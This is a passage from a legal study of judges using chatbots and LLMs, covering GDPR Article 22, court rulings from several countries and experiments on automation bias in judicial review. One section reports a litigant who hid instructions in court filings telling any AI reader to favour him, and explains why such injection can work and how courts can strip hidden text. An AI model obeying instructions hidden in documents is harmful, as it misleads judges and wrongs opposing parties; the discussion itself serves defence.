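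The case for treating the second judge's drafts as decisions is strong. They meet all three conditions as the CJEU interpreted them. The purpose of the ruling also supports this reading, because a court could otherwise avoid Article 22 by labelling the step that settles the dispute as preparation. If they are decisions, Article 22 would prohibit them unless an exception applied, and in France the only one available at present is explicit consent. The parties could also demand the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

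### One court controls both steps

SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas a judge who uses a model works for the court that issues the ruling. The CJEU expressly tied the danger of circumvention to the presence of three parties. If a court produces both the draft and the judgment, a litigant knows whom to ask. The draft also doesn't need to count as a decision, because a judgment that a judge signs without real review is already a solely automated decision.

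This objection is strong but not conclusive. The CJEU based its result on the wording of Article 22 and used the gap in protection only as support, so the ruling is not clearly limited to cases with three parties. The gap can also reappear if an outside company runs the model and keeps its instructions, filters and training data secret. The court may then be responsible for an explanation it cannot give, much like OQ's bank. The problem is worse if the judge has used a private chatbot account without the court's knowledge.

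For a court that runs its own model, however, *Uber* is the closer comparison. The difference matters for a judge who reads the draft first, then spends an hour with the whole file, finds the draft convincing and signs it. This is real human involvement under the Amsterdam approach, so Article 22 does not apply. But under a literal reading of *SCHUFA*, the judge may have drawn strongly on a solely automated decision, even though a careful review followed.

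That reading is too broad. If every influential recommendation were itself a solely automated decision, human review inside an organisation would hardly ever count, and the word "solely" would lose most of its meaning. The reading would also conflict with the European guidelines on meaningful human involvement. The better view is that a court's own draft is normally a preparatory step, and that the legal test should be whether the judge really decided. Under either approach, Article 22 applies when a judge signs drafts without opening the file.

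### Judges have to give reasons

A bank can refuse a loan in one sentence, but a judge must explain the result and may discover while writing the explanation that the result was wrong. For example, a judge explaining why the tenant should pay may notice that the photographs are undated.

This objection is a good one when the program gives only a score. If it told the judge only that the tenant had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the judge would still have to find arguments and might discover that they supported the other side. An LLM removes that test because it supplies the arguments along with the result. The judge can then meet the duty to give reasons without having reasoned about the case, and the landlord can't tell from the text. The safeguard is the work of finding reasons, so the objection holds again if the judge writes the decisive passage before seeing the LLM's draft, or at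 least tries to write the opposite judgment and fails.

### The parties are heard and can appeal

OQ had no chance to speak to anyone at SCHUFA before it calculated her score. The tenant and the landlord, by contrast, can submit evidence, answer each other and often attend a hearing, and whoever loses may be able to appeal. These rights resemble the safeguards in Article 22.

But in the GDPR, safeguards are conditions for using an exception to the ban, and having them does not show that a decision was not automated. The judges in *SCHUFA* treated these as separate questions. A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and safeguards are required even then. Good procedure could help a parliament justify a law on automated small claims, but it cannot replace that law.

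A hearing can still be evidence of who decided. The Amsterdam judges counted it against Uber that nobody had talked to the drivers. A judge who has questioned the landlord for half an hour about the photographs has probably formed an opinion that did not come from a model. When the court decides a case on paper, the judge may read only the model's summary of the parties' arguments. The parties don't normally see the draft either, so they can't point out that it leaves out the first inventory.

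An appeal can correct a wrong result if the appeal judges read the file themselves and don't start from another draft by the same model. But the landlord can appeal only after losing, and has to pay for the appeal and know what to challenge. A French dispute over €900 generally allows no ordinary appeal, so no court would normally recheck the inventories for what the draft had missed.

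## Judges who used chatbots and how their rulings fared, 2023 to 2026

Most public knowledge of judges' chatbot use comes from judges who disclosed it or accidentally left traces of it in a ruling. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026), an Argentine article on the constitutional limits of such use, cites a database of more than 850 cases worldwide in which AI-fabricated citations reached a court. Lawyers and litigants account for most of them. The cases involving judges are few and come from very different legal systems, so they are weak evidence of how often judges use chatbots, but they show which legal grounds courts rely on when judges use them.

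### The Cartagena ruling, 2023

In Colombia, the mother of an autistic boy asked his health insurer to waive his therapy fees and pay for transport. She then brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A municipal court ruled for her in December 2022, and Judge Juan Manuel Padilla García of the First Labour Court of Cartagena upheld that decision on 30 January 2023.

Padilla included questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. TweakTown's *Judge uses ChatGPT in Colombian court case* translates one question as "Is an autistic minor exonerated from paying fees for their therapies?" Another was whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. According to PC Gamer's *A Colombian Judge claims to have used ChatGPT*, Padilla said the aim was to save drafting time after checking the information.

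In August 2024, the Corte Constitucional de Colombia found no breach of due process in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It had reviewed the case because it was unsure whether a judge or an AI had decided it, and whether the reasons contained hallucinations. In his judgment, Padilla first stated the position he would defend, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with the same facts, and concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. ChatGPT appeared in the judgment only after that conclusion. The court inferred that Padilla had already made the decision, so ChatGPT had not replaced him.

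This timing test fits the distinction between drafting aids and decision aids well, but the evidence for it was weak. Judges may not think in the order they write, and Padilla had also written that the arguments "will be determined in line with the use of artificial intelligence". A better reason to think ChatGPT made no difference is that the municipal court had reached the same result eight weeks earlier, and Colombian statutes exempt disabled people from these fees for rehabilitation.

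The Corte Constitucional de Colombia found that Padilla had not fully met its standards of transparency and responsibility, even though he had openly used ChatGPT. It did not object on privacy grounds, because Padilla had not given ChatGPT the boy's medical history or any personal data about the parties. It listed twelve principles for courts, including verification and human control, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance. The resulting guidelines require judges to verify AI output, disclose their use of AI and keep a detailed record, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

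Lord Justice Birss, an appeal judge in England, described a more modest use in 2023. De Cooman quotes him as saying that the tool had only done a task he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer and could recognise the result as right. The use he described was purely as a drafting aid, but his own account is the only evidence for it.

### A Dutch estimate about solar panels, 2024

In June 2024 a district judge in Nijmegen decided a dispute between two homeowners. One had added a floor to a house, and the other wanted compensation because the taller building shaded their solar panels. The judge used ChatGPT to help estimate the average lifespan of solar panels and the average price of electricity, and said so in the reasons for the ruling. Jacobs, in *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict*, reports that this was the first known case of its kind in the Netherlands.

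Figures like these can determine much of an award. Suppose the shade costs the owner 300 kilowatt-hours a year at €0.30 each, or €90. If the panels have 12 years left, the loss is €1,080, and if they have 17 years left, it is €1,530. A chatbot's answer about lifespan could therefore change the award by €450. The judge still decides who is liable and how to calculate the loss, but the model supplies a fact on which the sum depends, so it is a decision aid for that part of the ruling.

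The obvious legal objection concerns civil procedure rather than data protection. Dutch civil judges may generally use only facts that the parties have put forward, apart from facts and rules of experience that are common knowledge. An average electricity price might count as common knowledge, but the lifespan of panels of a certain age is more doubtful. If the judge did not show the parties the figure before ruling, neither could dispute it. The same would be true if the judge had looked it up on a website, although the losing party could have checked the website afterwards. No higher court seems to have ruled on the point.

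De Cooman tested the Dutch ruling and two Colombian ones against the EU AI Act's duty to ensure that people who use AI for an organisation understand it well enough. Judging by the rulings, none of the judges had met this duty, because none mentioned verifying the chatbot's answers. The test was hypothetical, since the duty began to apply only in February 2025 and does not bind Colombian courts. A judge may also check an answer without saying so, as Padilla's statement about saving time suggests, but a party who has only the judgment can't tell whether the judge did.

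De Cooman also points to OpenAI's European terms of use of April 2025, which prohibited using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material effect on that person, expressly including legal decisions. The Dutch judge's question was about solar panels, so it would hardly have broken such a rule. A judge who uploaded the deposit file to a private account and asked who should win would probably have broken it. That would breach a contract with OpenAI but would not by itself invalidate the judgment.

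### Two American withdrawals and a British disclosure, 2025

In July 2025 two federal judges in the United States withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In a securities case against the company CorMedix, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had misquoted earlier decisions and misstated their outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

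Neither ruling had disclosed any use of AI. The judges gave their explanations in October, in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

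Both judges corrected their own rulings because the texts were wrong, so no higher court had to decide anything, and whether a person had really decided the cases never became an issue. Neither judge had used a chatbot personally, so rules about what a judge may ask a model would have covered these cases only if they also applied to the staff who prepare the drafts. A judge who does not know that a draft comes partly from a model also has no reason to look for the kind of mistakes that models make.

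A British tax judge took the opposite approach the same year. In *VP Evans v HMRC*, Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal disclosed having used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary had made available to judges, mainly to summarise documents. McNall treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and did not use the tool for legal research. The ruling was on an application for disclosure of documents, which the judge decided on paper without having to assess anyone's honesty. Nobody appears to have challenged this use of the tool. The disclosure gives the parties much more information than silence would, but they still have to trust that the judge checked the summaries.

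### The leftover sentence in Esquel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed over the evidence. While reading the judgment, the appeal judges noticed a sentence just before section IV that plainly came from a chatbot. It presented the section as "re-edited", without quotations, and ready to copy and paste.

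In Section IV of the ruling, the judge rejected the defence's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with the defendant and his car. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (October 2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Directives on generative AI from Chubut's highest court required human control and validation of every result, and the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel reasoned that a judge who signs a text with the chatbot's introduction still in it has not supervised it properly. Section IV contained the names of people involved in the trial, which suggested to them that the judge had given the names to the chatbot despite a duty to protect confidential data. They also objected that the judge had not recorded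 the instruction to the chatbot, so neither they nor the parties could trace the reasoning. They thought it probable that the judge had delegated the decision, which Argentine procedure forbids. They admitted that they would never have found out without the chatbot's leftover introduction.

The evidence that the judge delegated the decision was weaker than this suggests. The word "re-edited" implies that an earlier version existed. The judge may have written that version and used the chatbot only to tidy up a decision already made, but the chatbot could equally have produced both versions. The appeal judges did not know which had happened, and they treated that uncertainty as a reason to annul the ruling.

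The prosecutors took the case to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 (*Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). The court held that a judgment is void only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Breaking the AI directives, which judges must follow, does not automatically meet that test, and neither does being unable to reconstruct how a ruling came about.

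The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut argued more generally that appeal judges review the reasons in the judgment, not the thinking behind them. It said that deliberation is secret and that judges would lose some independence if they had to account for every source they consulted or discarded. It still insisted that human control must be real and critical and must take place before the judge issues the ruling. The court sent the case back to a differently composed appeal chamber to decide the defence's original objections. Its decision reversed the annulment of the conviction but left the appeal against the conviction open.

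The reversal is partly sensible, because a retrial is a drastic response to a chatbot that may only have improved somebody's prose, and it would have put the victims and witnesses through the case again. But the court requires real human control, yet allows appeal judges to look only at the text, which rarely shows whether anybody exercised that control. A defendant must also prove concrete harm, which requires knowing what the model contributed, and the court allows the judge to keep that secret.

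Giammalva Bonfigli raises a different objection to the annulment, arguing that it matters less who wrote a draft than whether anyone can verify that the judge examined it critically. Clerks have long written drafts for judges to sign, and nobody seriously argues that this deprives litigants of their lawful judge. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk is an identifiable official who is subject to discipline and knows the file. But clerks make mistakes too, and some judges sign their drafts without reading them.

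This is a good answer to the claim that a judge must write every word. Article 22 does not cover a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread, because a person made that decision. But if the clerk copied the draft from a model without reading it, and the judge signs it, also unread, that signature may complete a solely automated decision.

### An arbitrator, an acting judge and silence in Europe, 2026

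In Canada, the Québec Superior Court went further than the Chubut court on 22 April 2026, when it set aside an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a dispute over millions of dollars between a healthcare provider and a public health body. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrator had rejected the claim, and an AI had invented the legal sources in the award. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose, so the case is not directly about judges.

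The court accepted that a decision-maker may use AI for research, structuring arguments and drafting. It did not accept effectively delegating the legal analysis or the decision to AI, or adopting AI output without careful review. Its reasons were that the parties had chosen this arbitrator and could expect that person to decide, and that they were entitled to that person's own explanation. Minor AI use does not necessarily invalidate an award, but here the invented sources were central to the reasoning.

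The second of these reasons also applies to courts, but the first applies less well because nobody chooses the judge in a deposit case. The same court, the Cour supérieure du Québec, has also issued guidelines that bar its judges from delegating any part of their decision-making to an AI system.

The Québec and Chubut rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Anyone can detect invented sources by looking them up, so the Québec court did not need to know how the arbitrator had worked. The Esquel judgment contained a stray sentence but, as far as the appeal judges reported, no invented law. If the arbitrator had asked the model for a complete award and every citation had been real, the delegation would still have failed the stated test, but the losing party would have found it very hard to prove that the delegation had happened.

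A similar challenge was under way in South Africa in May 2026. Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026) reports that a parent appealing a child maintenance judgment had identified up to eleven references in it that nobody could verify. These are one side's allegations, and unverifiable citations do not prove that the judge used AI.

In France, the reported problems came from the parties. Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false case-law references in their written arguments and notes that, as of March, no French court had imposed a sanction for them. No higher court in France is known to have reviewed a judge's use of an LLM. French judges have new rules of conduct, such as the AI ethics charter that the Cour de cassation announced on 22 October in *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique*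 (2026).

In Belgium, how far judges and lawyers must disclose their use of AI is still an open question, according to Nolet de Brauwere (2026), a senior member of the public prosecutor's office at the Court of Cassation. In *Science sans conscience n'est que ruine de l'âme*, a speech opening the judicial year on 1 September 2026, Nolet de Brauwere asked why they should owe less transparency than university students, and conceded that help with rewording a text is not always easy to distinguish from delegating the writing. The leftover sentence in Esquel illustrates the difficulty, since it is consistent with both.

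### Hidden instructions in court filings

On 6 August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a self-represented litigant who had hidden instructions in his filings for any AI system reading them to favour him. The man suspected that the court was using AI. The judge barred him from filing electronically, so he now has to bring documents to the clerk's office in person. *Soupçonnant le tribunal d'utiliser l'IA, un homme insère des « prompts »* (2026), published on the French technology site Developpez.com, describes his attempt as the first of its kind by a litigant.

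The attempt could work in principle because a model receives the judge's instruction and the case file as one text. Developers train models to ignore orders inside documents, but this training does not always work. A party could therefore influence a summary or draft with words that neither the judge nor the opponent can see.

Hidden text in court documents is a risk even for modest uses such as summaries, because a manipulated summary can mislead a judge who then decides the case alone. It is also unfair to the opposing party, who cannot reply to an argument that only the machine can read. A judge who reads the original documents before the summary has some protection, since the hidden text has no effect on a human reader. Courts can also use software to remove or flag text that people can't see.

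Secrecy about AI use offers much less protection. The man in Connecticut only had to think the court might be using a model. His sanction did not depend on whether the trick had worked, so courts can avoid an awkward inquiry into how a judge prepared a ruling.

### The grounds courts relied on

Sorted by legal ground, the decisions look like this:

| Ground | Decision | How the ground affected the result |
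|---|---|---|
| Fair trial | Corte Constitucional de Colombia | No breach, because the judge decided before asking ChatGPT |
| Fair trial | Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel | Conviction annulled for probable delegation; reversed in 2026 |
| Reasons | Québec Superior Court, as Taylor Wessing reports | Award set aside because its core rested on invented sources |
| Reasons | US federal judges | Rulings withdrawn by the judges themselves because of errors |
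| Judicial independence | Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut | Judge need not reveal how the ruling came about |
| Data protection | Corte Constitucional de Colombia | Privacy respected, because the judge entered no personal data |
| Data protection | Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel | Names in the text counted against the judge, but the higher court held that such a breach does not automatically void a ruling |

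Faulty reasons were the most effective ground for challenging these rulings, because a party can prove them from the judgment alone. Judicial independence made challenges harder by protecting the judge from questions. Data protection was never decisive. Where it came up, it concerned the confidentiality of what the judge had typed into the chatbot, rather than the Article 22 issue of whether a person really made the decision.

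As of December 2026, no known ruling applies Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 47 of the French act to a judge's use of an LLM. One reason is that most of the known cases come from outside the EU. The Dutch case is an exception, but it would have been a poor test of Article 22 because the judge apparently asked a chatbot about solar panels and electricity prices and then personally decided the neighbours' dispute. Nothing in the reported cases suggests that a model evaluated anyone's personality, so the stricter first paragraph of Article 47 would probably not have applied even in France.

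The Esquel case comes closer to what the European bans cover, although a criminal case would fall under Article 11 of the directive on criminal matters instead of Article 22. Even if the chatbot wrote section IV unaided, the judge had held a trial and heard witnesses before convicting, so the conviction as a whole was hardly a solely automated decision. The defence would have to argue that the ruling on the evidence was a separate decision. *SCHUFA* gives that argument some support, because the CJEU treated an earlier step as the decision when a later one depended heavily on it.

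The defence would then need evidence of how the judge had worked. French judges also deliberate in secret, and a French court could follow Chubut in refusing to consider anything beyond the written reasons. But it could not then apply the European test of human involvement, which requires other evidence, such as a log of the drafting. A litigant who finds a sentence written by a chatbot in a French judgment today would do better to check the citations first, since a false one might be enough to overturn the ruling without an inquiry into who wrote it.

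## Experiments on whether judges correct machine advice, 2019 to 2026

Article 22 and the second paragraph of Article 47 stop applying once a person has really taken part in a decision, on the assumption that this person might change the result. Readers of a judgment can seldom tell whether the judge did more than sign it, as the Esquel case illustrated. Researchers can learn more from experiments, because when they know which advice was wrong, they can count how many people followed it.

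The main worry is automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces it to technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can reinforce each other. Psychologists had documented the bias in aviation and other fields long before LLMs.

### Risk scores in American courts

Most of the early evidence comes from criminal courts in the United States. A program uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend, and a judge then decides on bail or the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found that judges often departed from the advice and that it had at most modest effects on their decisions.

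In Virginia, judges' departures from the advice varied with the offender's age, marital status, job and race, and Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice implied. A study of 62 bail judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although an address was a poor predictor of behavior before trial.

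Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. They randomly assigned whether the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The 70 per cent figure does not measure reliance, since the judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without it.

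Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and note that in Virginia the advice lost influence over time. This is only partly reassuring about LLMs, because a bail score leaves the judge to write the reasons, while an LLM can draft them. A trial may also understate reliance. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to an algorithm the more often its advice appears. If real judges behave this way, a trial that withholds the advice in many cases will find less reliance than there would be in a court that uses it in every case.

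### How often judges change drafts and how often they catch errors

The *change rate* is the share of all drafts that reviewers change, and the *catch rate* is the share of wrong drafts that they correct. A court can calculate its change rate by comparing drafts with signed rulings, but it can calculate its catch rate only if it knows which drafts were wrong.

In hypothetical court A, a model writes 1,000 drafts, 80 of which reach the wrong result. The judges catch and correct 24 of these (30 per cent), so the court issues 56 wrong rulings, although a human signed each one. If the judges change nothing else, their change rate is 2.4 per cent. The table compares court A with two other hypothetical courts that also review 1,000 drafts each.

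| Hypothetical court | Wrong drafts | Drafts changed | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct results made wrong | Wrong rulings issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 56 |
| B | 25 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 300 | 24 | 20 | 76 |

Courts A and B have the same change rate, but judges in court B catch 96 per cent of the wrong drafts and issue only one wrong ruling. Judges in court C change 30 per cent of the drafts, mostly to improve the wording, and overturn 20 correct results. Court C appears to review drafts most actively, but it issues the most wrong rulings.

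A low change rate, even zero, could therefore mean that the drafts were good or that the review was superficial.

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the officials disagree with the program only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The officials may well be trusting it blindly, especially since it does not show them the 18 per cent figure. But an 18 per cent chance of reoffending could still be much higher than the average prisoner's, in which case they may have been right to accept the label.

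### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo and colleagues then tested how people respond to wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also received advice that they believed came from an AI system. The advice fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the advice before or after giving their own judgment.

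Of the 74 people who judged first, 66 per cent got the third case right before they saw the advice, compared with 37 per cent of the 76 who had already seen the wrong advice.

Participants also had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. In the third case, where the advice was wrong, they evidently found it easier to reject the advice than to work out the right answer. Of the 150 participants, 25 endorsed the wrong advice, 58 replaced it with the right answer, and 67 settled on a medium probability of guilt. By the measures above, the change rate for this case was 83 per cent, but the catch rate was only 39 per cent.

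The experiment also bears on the Dutch data protection authority's suggestion that reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. In the group that judged first, 49 people had the right answer before they saw the wrong advice, but only 32 gave it afterwards. At least 17 people therefore gave up a correct judgment, so judging first did not always protect them from wrong advice. People who judged first also did worse when the advice was good. In that group, 35 per cent judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 63 per cent of those who saw the advice first.

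In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. People who saw the wrong advice first again judged less accurately, even though the statements were clearer this time and pointed plainly one way.

Real judges might resist wrong advice better than the participants, who had no legal role, only a few statements to read and no defendant whose freedom depended on their answer. Agudo and colleagues defend their choice of participants by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but that work concerned risk predictions, which require less legal skill than a judgment. The fictitious system gave no reasons, whereas an LLM's draft would have included arguments for the wrong verdict.

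### LLM recommendations on unpaid debts

A 2026 experiment from Los Angeles on default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant does not respond, comes much closer to the deposit case. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt collection cases. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge decides. The evidence is all on paper, as in the small claims that CEPEJ suggested for pilot projects.

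Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10 per cent awarded too much, and 32 per cent needed corrected paperwork before being granted. Among 1,000 real judgments like these, the court should have refused about 40 and reduced the sum in about 100, a useful comparison for the 56 wrong rulings of hypothetical court A.

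The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each of seven requirements, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passages in the file supporting its answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the recommendations. Three trained annotators had checked every case beforehand, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

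Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for students without it. They took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 49 for the others. The two groups completed 204 reviews each, and the table shows how many defective filings each found.

| Consequence of the defect | Defective filings | Found without the assistant | Found with the assistant |
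|---|---|---|---|
| The court should refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| The court should reduce the sum | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| The claimant should correct the paperwork | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The clear improvement was in noticing that a creditor had asked for more than the original claim. The difference for the most serious defects was a single case, which could easily be due to chance.

These figures measure how well the students caught creditors' mistakes. The assistant also made mistakes, and the students who used it corrected most of them. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly, which is a clear example of automation bias. This bias affected few cases, and the gains from good recommendations were larger.

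The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Adding a student raised the assistant's accuracy by one to three percentage points on six requirements and lowered it by about two points on the seventh, and these differences may be due to chance. The students did correct errors, though a supporter of automation could argue from these results that the human adds very little. The bans do not depend on whether a person improves the average result. Unless one of its exceptions applied, Article 22 would forbid the assistant to decide the cases alone, even if it were more accurate than the court's staff.

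The assistant's design probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations they could check against evidence reduced this. A draft that quotes the first inventory and gives the page is therefore safer than one that only argues well. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut the students' time by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is awkward for courts because summarising is one of their main uses of generative AI.

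Court staff have more experience than the students but less time, and no checklist like the one in the experiment. In a random sample of more than 90 real requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Staff who are used to approving almost everything might accept almost all of the assistant's recommendations, or its warnings might make them more alert. The documents contained the answers for all seven requirements, so the experiment did not test questions such as whether a landlord's account is believable.

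A model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to which drafts a busy judge should read most closely. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) put 60 cases on Indian contract law to three chatbots and counted the wrong answers given with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave four, Perplexity nine and Meta AI 19. Many of the errors came from applying rules that parliament had since changed.

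### Sitting judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest study of LLMs in court, involved professional judges and their own cases. The 1,559 volunteers were about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, 180 to receive it with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course.

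Courts resolved more cases in districts where a larger share of judges had received the tool with training. In a district with the median share, about 20 per cent, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. The researchers also had a GPT model compare rulings each judge wrote before and after the training period. The model rated the later ruling higher in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the tool and training, and in 42 per cent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model about as often as with each other, roughly 70 per cent of the time.

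None of these figures measures the share of the chatbot's errors that judges caught. Appeals may not reveal every error, because a litigant may not notice one or may lack the money to appeal, and it will take years to see how many rulings higher courts reverse. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a news feature, says the researchers did not report how often the chatbot hallucinated. In the comparison group, which did not have JudgeGPT, 55 per cent of judges said they often used generative AI.

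In the chat logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60 per cent of their prompts. In about a fifth, they used the chatbot as a drafting aid, telling it to write or edit something after they had apparently decided on the conclusion. In another fifth, they used it as a decision aid, asking it to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much input from them. Training shifted use towards improving and summarising text, but delegation was not rare even though the programme warned judges about uncritical reliance.

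The logs do not record what the judges did with the answers. A judge may ask for a complete order, find it poor and write a different one. The researchers would have to match individual chats with signed orders to learn how often that happened, and somebody would have to reread the case file to learn whether the judge was right to reject the draft.

### Models and judges on the same case

Other researchers have given models and judges the same case separately. These comparisons show where a model's draft is likely to differ from the decision a judge would reach alone.

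In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The versions differed in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether precedent supported or contradicted the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved much like the model.

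Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by the chatbot Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT-4o still dismissed sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. A later experiment on choice of law again found the models formalist and the judges inconsistent, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

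These results make it harder to define a wrong draft. If a judge reads GPT-4o's draft in the war crimes case and changes the outcome because the defendant seems decent, the judge may have corrected an overly rigid ruling or introduced an error into one that applied precedent correctly. Posner and Saran lean towards the first view because they assume experienced judges are generally better at judging than students. The losing party would probably take the second view. Researchers who counted the change as a corrected error would be assuming that the first view is right.

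Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Unlike the human participants, the models did not balance legal rules against justice in the particular case, and they largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law. Instructions can therefore strongly affect the result. If a court's software supplier has included a hidden instruction to apply the law strictly, a judge who reads only the draft cannot tell how much it influenced the outcome.

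*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of criminal sentencing, found a strong correlation between the sentences that LLMs proposed and those that courts had imposed. The results were consistent across repeated runs and different models. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out systematic error, since a model that added six months to every sentence would still correlate perfectly with the courts. The consistency may not extend to other legal questions. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* (2026) describes research in which models reached different answers on the same facts and law.

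A model's draft may also depend on how well each side argued. The persuadability research described in the opening section found that models can be "very persuadable", its co-author Suttle told The Irish Times (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026). Suttle accepted that judges must be open to argument, but did not accept that a skilled advocate should outweigh the law and the facts. If the landlord has a lawyer and the tenant does not, the model may present the landlord's case as the stronger one, and the judge would have to go back to the tenant's letters to notice.

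No judge in any of these comparisons worked from a model's answer, so the comparisons do not test the interaction that matters for the bans. Several of the models are also much less capable than those of December 2026. Newer models may make fewer legal errors, but that does not mean reviewers will catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

### When the parties' names change the result

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a parent's sex affects how models would divide the care of children after a divorce under Czech law. The researchers named the parents Adam and Eve in one version of the case and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. They attributed one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence, to one parent. They ran each combination 20 times on four models: GPT-5 nano (OpenAI), Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google)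 and Llama 3.3 (Meta).

The table shows the average percentage of care that GPT-5 nano proposed for the parent with the problem. Parent 1 has Adam's place in the story and Parent 2 has Eve's.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against the other parent | 1.9 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Heavy drinking | 28.2 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 28.4 |
| Hidden debts | 46.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
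| Control over the children's contacts | 40.3 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 |

A violent Eve kept far more time with the children than a violent Adam, but the difference reversed without the names, which suggests that the names mattered. For heavy drinking, the gap was wider without the names, so it probably came from the rest of the story, in which Parent 2 had taken parental leave and earned less. Those details may themselves have suggested that Parent 2 was the mother.

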